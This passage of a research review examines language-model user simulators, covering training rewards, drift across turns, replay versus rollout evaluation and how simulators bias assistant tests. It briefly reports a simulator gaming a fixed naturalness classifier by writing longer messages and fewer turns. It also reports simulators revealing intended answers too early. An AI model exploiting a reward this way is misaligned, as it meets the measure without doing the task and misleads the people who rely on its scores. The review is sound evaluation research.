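Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats one of its own messages word for word or starts writing as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. The simulator receives only a general description of the task, while the model that measures coverage has the full list of details, so copying the description adds little coverage. The termination reward is positive if the simulator ends the conversation once it has conveyed every detail, and negative if it ends the conversation earlier.

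The naturalness reward comes from a classifier that reads all the user turns and estimates whether a person wrote them. The researchers retrained it every 25 steps on new rollouts, because the simulator learned to exploit a fixed one. Within 75 steps, it had maximised its reward from the fixed classifier by writing longer messages and fewer turns. In the final test, only 11.3% of rollouts from the simulator trained with the fixed classifier were classified as human by at least one of three detectors, compared with 42.0% without any naturalness reward and 71.8% with the retrained classifier.

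The researchers ran each simulator four times on 2,000 tasks and compared the results with real conversations. An empty turn conveys no detail of the task, and a repetition-only turn conveys only details the user has already given. GPT-5.6 Sol represents assistant models instructed to act as users.

| Measure | Real users | GPT-5.6 Sol | UserLM-8b | UserLM-2.0, SFT only | UserLM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
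| Task details conveyed | 96.0% | 79.7% | 64.2% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Details repeated | 38.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| Repetition-only turns | 33.3% | 45.1% | 24.0% | 31.8% | 33.0% |
| Empty turns | 6.9% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 18.6% | 4.3% |
| Words per detail (median) | 34 | 83 | 204 | 54 | 59 |

Reinforcement learning mainly improved coverage and removed empty turns. Repetition was already close to the human level after SFT, so little of that result can be due to training on rollouts. Messages remained much wordier than real ones and became slightly longer per detail.

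The rollouts also became easier to recognise by the strictest test. For each simulator, the researchers trained a detector on that simulator's conversations. The average probability it gave to a human author fell from 25.3% after SFT to 9.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. A second detector, trained on the output of many simulators, also gave a lower probability after reinforcement learning. Only Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave a higher one. The overall naturalness rate still rose slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%, because a conversation passes if any one of the three detectors classifies it as human. Training on rollouts therefore improved the behaviour that the reward described, but left other regularities that a new detector could find.

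The study provides some evidence about change over turns. In conversations of at most six turns, real users conveyed 56% of the details in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 70% to 77%. The simulators trained only with SFT did not convey too much at the start, but they fell behind later. By the end, UserLM-8b had conveyed 68% of the details and UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning had conveyed 80%, compared with 90% for the finished UserLM-2.0. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced a shortfall that grows during the conversation. However, simulated users that leave early or wander off the task would produce the same shortfall even if their own earlier messages had no effect on them.

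Harder tasks show a similar pattern. With one detail to convey, about 95% of conversations passed the naturalness test both before and after reinforcement learning. With seven details, the pass rate rose from 38% to 53%. Tasks with more details usually take longer, so this gain may reflect less drift. But they are also more demanding and give the detectors more text, so the evidence is only indirect.

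### Consistency is a different goal

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated patients, students and chat partners to stay in character. They rewarded lines that fitted the persona's description and the speaker's earlier lines, as well as stable answers to questions about the speaker. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

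Making a simulator more consistent makes it more like people only while it is less consistent than they are. In Kamoi's meetings, real participants sometimes contradicted themselves, while GPT-4.1 never did. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with personas. A language model derived a profile of each user from a real conversation, including traits such as familiarity with computers, and then rated how well the user's messages matched it. Real users scored 0.72 out of 1 against their own profiles, and a model instructed to follow the profiles scored 0.90. The difference was larger when another company's model did the rating (0.58 and 0.86).

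Rewarding the simulator for matching these profiles would therefore make it behave less like people. A better target would be the human rate of inconsistency, ideally set separately for each kind, because people may be impatient in one message and polite in the next but rarely contradict themselves about facts such as whether they have children.

### A speaker state that changes with the conversation

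Fixed descriptions can also mislead a simulator if they come from the end of a conversation. Suppose a shop assistant can recommend either of two items, and customers buy one 80% of the time when it is recommended and the other 20%. In the training logs, the assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the customers bought something. A simulator trained with the labels "buys" and "does not buy" receives one of them before each conversation, in the same proportions as in the logs. If a new assistant always recommends the item that sells 80% of the time, 80% of real customers will buy it, but only 50% of simulated ones will.

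Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label contains information about the old assistant's later actions. They also prove that it can get worse as the conversation gets longer. They measure it by the ratio of the correct probability of the simulated user's turns to the probability that the simulator gives them. If the new assistant makes this ratio vary by at least η at every turn, the ratio's variance after *T* turns is at least (1 + η)^*T* − 1. With η = 0.125, the value in one of their examples, the variance is at least 2.2 after ten turns. Unlike the quadratic bound from imitation learning, this is a lower bound, so the error must grow if the assumptions hold. The result applies only to labels that depend on the assistant's behaviour, not to self-generated history in general.

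One solution is to let the simulated user's state change during the conversation. To prepare the training data, a language model reads each real conversation only up to a given turn and describes the user's mood, mental effort and current aim. The simulator learns to write this description before each message. Another version also receives the assistant's instructions, so that it can learn how users respond to different assistant styles.

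The first test used rollouts based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with a model that imitated the original assistant.

| Measure | Real users | SFT without labels | SFT with whole-conversation summary | SFT with changing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per turn | 113 | 86 | 81 | 110 |
| Refines the request step by step | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
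| Very detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

The changing state brought conversation and message lengths close to the human figures. The last three rows do not support the claim by Tennenholtz's team that the changing state resolves the distortions of the other methods. Simulated users still refined their requests much less often than people did, and nearly twice as many simulated users as people wrote very detailed requests. The share of unresolved tasks was further from the human figure than with either of the other simulators.

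In the second test, simulated customers shopped for shoes with four assistants that had not appeared in training. The study also included conversations between real people and these assistants. For one very terse assistant, the paper gives a rare turn-by-turn comparison, reporting how many simulated and real users had expressed a negative emotion by each turn.

| By turn | Real users | Whole-conversation label | Changing state | Changing state and assistant's instructions |
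|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 21.5% | 15.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 25.0% | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 18.0% | 11.8% |

The cumulative gap between real users and the simulator with whole-conversation labels grows from 3.7 to 14.0 points. If we count only the users who first became negative at each turn, the simulator exceeded real users by 3.7, 4.1, 2.7, 2.6 and 0.9 points, so the excess did not grow over the conversation. The full method removed this excess at every turn, within the margin of error, so in this case it seems to have corrected a constant fault in the simulator rather than drift.

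The paper's best-known figure for stability, growth of about 0.01 per turn, refers to how much simulated users vary in the amount they write, compared with real users. The researchers counted all the words each user wrote in a conversation and divided the variance among simulated users by the variance among real ones. A ratio of 1 means that simulated users differ in word count as much as real users do. For the simulator with whole-conversation labels, the ratio rose from 1.76 in conversations of two turns to 7.19 in those of six or more, or about 42% per turn. With a changing state and the assistant's instructions, it rose from 1.03 to 1.07, or about 1% per turn. With the state alone, it grew by about 6% per turn.

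This is good evidence that the method keeps the variety of message lengths realistic with unfamiliar assistants. It does not mean that fidelity falls by only 1% per turn, because each ratio comes from a different set of conversations, grouped by length, and word count is a poor measure of content. The estimates for the longest conversations also rest on few examples, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.93 to 1.57 for the full method and 1.18 to 16.27 for whole-conversation labels.

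A changing state makes it harder to guarantee that a particular situation will occur in a test. The researchers partly solved this by fixing the user's initial mood and a rule for how that mood responds to the assistant. With an average rule, between 9.8% and 16.6% of simulated users became frustrated, depending on the assistant, compared with 8.1% to 13.4% of real users. With a rule for impatient users, the share ranged from 9.8% with an empathetic assistant to 38.6% with a dry and long-winded one. When a label specified that the user ends up frustrated, 75% to 78% of simulated users did, whichever assistant they talked to.

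*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed state and much longer conversations. Before each message, the simulator updates a record of the user's unresolved goals, trust in the assistant, values, mood and current concerns. A controller also selects a kind of behaviour, such as looking for information or giving feedback. Because the conversations are meant for training assistants, the simulated assistant can also see the record and respond to what the user has not expressed.

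The researchers compared this simulator with the same model playing the same personas without the record or the controller. A language model rated both in conversations of 20 and 40 turns. Their messages reflected the persona about equally well at the start, but by turn 20 the full simulator scored 0.66 standard deviations higher. Its advantage in how deeply the conversation explored its topic grew from 0.16 standard deviations over the first five turns to 1.22 over the first 30, then fell to 1.02 over all 40.

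A method that reduces drift should produce an advantage that starts small and grows. However, the comparison includes no human conversations, and real people may well refer less to their background and explore topics less deeply than either simulator. The assistant's access to the record could also have contributed to the advantage, since a reply that fits the user's concerns encourages the user to keep discussing them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish how well the approach works in long conversations with real users.

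### Reminders during the conversation

Reminders repeat part of the instruction and don't require retraining the model. Serval's reminder gave the correct record number before every message and worked in every run. Dongre's team repeated the customer's goal at two turns, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* repeated the student's full description. Both reminders helped only partly. The reminders' timing and content may both explain the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

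These experiments measure how well a model follows an instruction or agrees with another model, and none measures how human behaviour changes over a conversation. A student's symptoms might become less noticeable during a real lesson, in which case a reminder that keeps them constant would make the simulation less realistic.

Frequent reminders can also exaggerate whatever they mention, as Kamoi's list of uncooperative behaviours did. Facts such as an order number or a previous promise are probably safer to repeat than a list of habits, because the speaker doesn't have to display a fact in every message.

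### Which methods reduce drift itself?

The methods differ as much in their tests as in their results.

| Method | Scored on | Human baseline | Evidence about change over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | mainly single turns | yes | none from the single-turn tests |
| UserLM-2.0 | rollouts | yes | conveys more of the task by the end than before reinforcement learning |
| TRACER | rollouts of up to 15 turns | yes | none, because scores cover whole chats |
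| Persona-consistency training | rollouts | measures consistency, not likeness to people | less contradiction between turns |
| Changing state and assistant's instructions | rollouts, mostly short | yes | matches people's negative emotions at each turn |
| Mind2Dialogue | rollouts of 20 and 40 turns | no | advantage grows over the conversation |
| Repeated persona description | rollouts of 28 turns | no | persona changes more slowly |

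The studies with the longest conversations have no human baseline, and those with the best human data cover only a few turns. UserLM-2.0 has the most direct evidence of reducing a gap between simulated and human users that grows during a conversation, but only for how much information users convey. The changing state also did well at every turn, but the fault it corrected was already present at the first turn.

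Measuring the effect on drift itself would require testing each simulator before and after the change, once on human histories and once on its own. With *F* for fidelity, the reduction in the loss from self-generated history is

[*F*(after, own) − *F*(before, own)] − [*F*(after, human) − *F*(before, human)].

If a method raises fidelity by ten points on both kinds of history, it has not reduced the loss, even if its rollouts look better. The first DEBATE experiments allow this calculation for SFT, and they show almost no reduction. None of the evaluations of the newer methods described here reports all four values the calculation needs, which are fidelity on each kind of history with and without the method.

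TRACER compares training with and without multi-turn reinforcement learning. Both versions had supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, so the five-point difference in accuracy gives a rough idea of what training on complete rollouts adds. Some of that difference may come from the reward, because only a complete conversation has a final decision to score.

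## What does this mean for tests and training that use simulated conversations?

No training method has yet produced simulated users that match people over a whole conversation, so anyone testing an assistant has to decide how much of each conversation to simulate. One option is replay, which is next-turn prediction on the assistant's side. The new assistant receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Replay uses no simulator, so simulator errors cannot affect the result. The other option is a rollout with a user simulator.

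Suppose a user asked an older assistant for help with a cover letter. The assistant immediately wrote a full page, and the user spent the next three messages asking for cuts. A new assistant might have asked about the job first, but a replay from the user's fourth message gives it the long draft and an irritated user. The replay also ends after one reply, so the tester never learns how the user would have reacted to it. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that, for reasons like these, logged conversations are often unsuitable for testing new assistants, and that they may not cover rare situations.

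In a rollout, the new assistant could ask its question, but the answer would come from a simulated user that may be more patient and talkative than the real one. Every later turn would then build on that answer.

### Scores after borrowed histories

*Beyond Borrowed Histories*, published in July 2026, argues against replay for testing role-playing characters, which people talk to for company or entertainment. Tests of these characters usually give every model the same prepared dialogue to continue. This is less fair than it looks because each model has to build on someone else's writing.

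To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model rewrite the character's side of five real conversations, each more than 20 rounds long. It wrote one version that was specific and responsive to the user and another that was generic and repetitive. The user's messages and the events of the story stayed the same. Four models then wrote the character's next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

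Replies averaged 4.64 after the better histories and 4.30 after the worse ones. The paper compares both with a score of 4.43 for the original histories, which gives a gain of 0.21 and a loss of 0.13. These two figures are less reliable than the gap between the rewritten versions, because the four models never continued the original histories and the 4.43 comes from a single set of 100 reference replies. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above this reference even after the worse histories, presumably because it writes better.

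The gap between the rewritten versions was about a third of a point on average, but it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of history can therefore change how far apart two models appear. It hardly changed the models' ranking. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and they were 0.01 points apart after the worse histories.

A judge might also score a reply higher only because the earlier turns were well written. To check this, the researchers kept the replies fixed and swapped the histories the judge saw.

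| History shown to the judge | Reply written after the worse history | Reply written after the better history |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| Worse | 4.30 | 4.50 |

Averaged over the two rows, replies written after the better history scored 0.49 points higher. Averaged over the two columns, showing the judge the better history lowered the score by 0.16. The better histories therefore improved what the models wrote, but showing them to the judge partly hid the improvement. The paper attributes the lower scores to contrast, since a weak reply looks weaker next to good writing. Each reply also scored higher when shown with the history it was written for, so a mismatch in style may have contributed.

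Because these histories were rewritten, the experiment shows that a model's score is affected by text it didn't write, but not whether the model would do better or worse after its own replies. The user's messages were real throughout, so the experiment also provides no evidence about the errors of simulated users.

The paper's benchmark, PALATE, uses rollouts instead. The researchers fine-tuned a separate simulator for each of five volunteers on that volunteer's messages, then let the simulators talk freely with 16 models. To validate the simulators, the researchers replayed other conversations by the same volunteers and asked a judge to pick the real next message. The judge picked the simulator's message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But this tests next-turn prediction, and doing well at that does not guarantee realistic rollouts. In addition, all five volunteers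 had talked to the same model, so the data do not show how they would react to the other 15.

### How simulated users can mislead a test

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tried full rollouts and then chose replay for their main causal test. In one of the paper's two studies, 111 people solved a puzzle in the board game Othello with an AI coach and then two more without it. Participants who thought aloud more often while talking to the coach did better afterwards, but this correlation does not show that thinking aloud helped them.

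To get more conversations, the researchers had language models play the participants. They gave the models varied personas and 14 examples of real messages, and generated 270 conversations. The examples raised a measure of stylistic similarity to the human messages from 0.88 to 0.97.

The simulations reproduced some of the human patterns. Both real and simulated participants were much more likely to get the best move from the coach when they asked for it. But the odds of getting it were less than half as high when real participants thought aloud (an odds ratio of 0.44), and more than twice as high when simulated participants did (2.22).

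Li and colleagues observe that the simulated participants more often named specific squares and did several things in one message. A simulated participant may therefore have thought aloud and asked for a move in the same message. The analysis of human messages separated these two effects, but no such adjustment is reported for the simulations, so the reversal may partly be a statistical artefact. The researchers also did not measure whether the simulated participants became less realistic from turn to turn.

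The researchers then tested causes by replaying real messages. They kept the earlier conversation, the board and the coach the same, and had a language model change one feature of a participant's message. One change turned questions such as "Would a7 be a good move now?" into "What would be a good move now?" and raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%. Turning a question about the next move into one about the previous move raised the share of replies that described the board from 16% to 94%. Both shares rose with all four models they tried as the coach.

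This is strong evidence about the coach's next reply because nothing else changed, but it is not evidence about what participants learned. The replays also did not add or remove thinking aloud, so they do not test the pattern that the simulations had reversed.

Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied conversational search, in which people look for information over several messages. A language model instructed to play a searcher wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the human data. The researchers ran a keyword search with the simulated and human queries at the same points in the conversations. They scored the first five results by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top.

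| Query written by | Average score above the human queries, 116 turns from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Model instructed to play a searcher | 0.136 |
| Same, instructed to be brief | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.014 |

The human queries scored 0.016 on average, less than a ninth of the instructed simulator's score. On 86% of the turns, the human query found nothing relevant. On those turns, the instructed simulator's query found a relevant passage 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's did so 14% of the time. A company that required a score of 0.05 before releasing its search system would have approved it based on the instructed simulator's queries but rejected it based on the human ones.

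The bias was not detectable for any of the simulators on 41 turns from an easier 2023 collection. The search method may also have enlarged the bias, because people leave out what they have already said, and a keyword search on their latest message alone cannot recover it. When Zerhoudi and colleagues added the missing context to human queries from 2023, the same method's score rose from 0.088 to 0.225. A search system that fills in this context itself might show a smaller bias.

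The simulator also ranked search systems in much the same order as human assessors did, but it did this by judging passages that the systems had found using human questions. The result shows that a language model can judge relevance, but the test didn't cover whether queries written by a simulator would rank the systems correctly.

The human queries are themselves a stand-in, because the organisers of a research competition wrote them. The study compares single queries at given turns, so it provides no evidence of drift. However, a rollout would include this bias from the start.

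### Assistants trained with simulated users

An assistant that trains with a simulator adapts to the simulator's habits, including the unrealistic ones. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues measured the consequences by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages. The assistants trained by reinforcement learning on scores for whole conversations, and only the simulator differed between them.

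Then 283 people completed writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time over the untrained one, and 57% of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

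A test with the role-playing simulator would have missed this difference. In the next table, language-model judges scored conversations with three simulators from 0 to 100. The last simulator learned from later conversations with other assistants, and no assistant trained with it.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-playing simulator | Tested with fine-tuned simulator | Tested with unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator |
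|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

With the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants were nearly tied, and both appeared to have improved by 20 points. With either of the fine-tuned simulators, they were about 10 points apart. *IB-RL* (2026) reports the same problem for agents trained for strategic dialogue, which performed much worse with new partners than with the one they had trained with.

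Replay gave the same ranking as the human study. WildBench tests an assistant on 1,024 real conversations, giving it everything up to the user's last message and scoring its reply. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the role-play-trained one 64% of the time. The margin may be larger partly because WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training messages come from the same collection of conversations. When the role-playing simulator was given a real opening message, the assistant trained with it beat the original role-play-trained one 55% of the time.

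Training with a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but training with a larger fine-tuned simulator did. This suggests that greater general ability alone does not make a model a better simulator for training.

The study provides only indirect evidence about growth over turns. In tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the assistant trained with it and one trained with a role-playing simulator was larger in longer conversations. But this compares different conversations grouped by length, and the longer ones may involve harder tasks. In the human study, people's preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to grow from turn to turn, though the margins of error were wide. Each conversation continued from the reply the person preferred, so each assistant often had to build on the other's text.

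Wang and colleagues, who derived the quadratic bound for dialogue, compared training on fixed histories with training in rollouts. Their assistant, Gemma 3 4B, either tutored a simulated student in mathematics or helped a simulated user edit a document. They scored mathematics by the accuracy of the final answer and editing by BLEU, which measures how much wording the result shares with a reference document. Each figure is an average of three runs.

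| Training of the assistant | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Rollouts with an instructed simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Rollouts with a fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Rollouts helped in mathematics with either simulator. In editing, the assistant did worse after training with the instructed simulator than with no training. The paper reports that such simulators often accept bad work or reveal the intended answer too early. The second fault seems the more likely cause here. The assistant's reward came from comparing its final document with the reference, so the simulated user's approval did not add to it. But if the simulator revealed parts of the reference, the assistant could have learned to rely on hints that it did not get in the test.

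The advantage of the fine-tuned simulator is harder to interpret. Its training examples came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user, although Wang and colleagues describe the simulator as aligned with human behaviour. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The assistant was therefore trained with a simulator that imitated the model used to test it, and no people took part. The differences between the last row and the best alternative are also small (2.2 points in mathematics and 0.8 in editing) and within the variation between runs.

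### Testing a new assistant with 500 real conversations

Suppose a company has records of 500 people talking to its old assistant, each sending at least five messages, and wants to know whether a new assistant is better. The figures in this example are invented.

In a replay, the new assistant answers the fourth message of every conversation, and human raters compare its reply with the old one. They prefer the new reply in 290 of the 500 cases, or 58%, with a margin of error of about four points. The company can conclude that the new assistant usually writes a better reply at that point, after a history that the old assistant helped write. Testing it at every message would cover more situations, but replies within a conversation are not independent, so the sample would still be 500 people. Later messages also come only from people who did not give up on the old assistant. Even a clear preference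 for single replies does not show that users would finish sooner or succeed more often.

A short branch goes slightly further. The new assistant answers the real fourth message, a simulator writes the fifth, and the two continue for another turn or so before the test stops. Suh and colleagues suggest such branches for training assistants, following earlier work in reinforcement learning, but do not test the idea. The advantage is that the simulator has written little of the history: none of the eight turns before the fifth user message and one of the ten before the sixth. In a rollout from the real opening message, it would have written four of those ten.

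Branches also let the company check the simulator against what people wrote after the old assistant's replies. Suppose 40% of the real fifth messages complain or repeat a request. Given the same real histories, including the old assistant's fourth reply, the simulator writes such messages only 25% of the time. When the new assistant writes the fourth reply instead, the simulator's rate is 15%. The ten-point difference between the assistants has a margin of error of about five points, so it is some evidence that the new assistant causes fewer complaints or repeated requests.

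The real complaint rate for the new assistant remains uncertain. If the simulator always understates the rate by 15 percentage points, the real rate is 30%. If it always misses the same proportion of complaints, the real rate is 24%. If it reacts to the new assistant in a way that people would not, both corrections are wrong. The branches also begin with three replies from the old assistant, so they cannot show how a conversation would go if the new one had handled it from the start.

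Full rollouts can show this. They start from the 500 real opening messages, and the simulator also receives a description of what each person wanted. To avoid the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe, the company has to leave out of this description any wishes that the person formed only in response to the old assistant.

Suppose 60% of real users succeed with the old assistant, but 80% of simulated users do. With the new assistant, 85% of simulated users succeed. The company should not expect 85% of real users to succeed, because the simulator overestimated the old assistant's success rate by 20 points. It can't be sure of the five-point improvement either. More rollouts would reduce the margin of error but not the simulator's bias, and if that bias is more than five points larger for the new assistant, the new assistant is actually worse than the old one. The comparison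 would be more convincing if the new assistant also did better with a simulator built in another way, preferably one that neither assistant had trained with.

Rollouts are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the new assistant forgets at the twelfth turn that the user is allergic to nuts, a person can read the transcript and check whether the simulated user's earlier messages are plausible. If they are, the failure is real, even if the simulator is unrepresentative. A test that finds no failures is less informative, because simulated users seldom misunderstand, evade questions or leave.

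The company needs a trial with real people to learn how many users will succeed. With 100 users, it could estimate the success rate to within about ten points, which is half the simulator's error on the old assistant.
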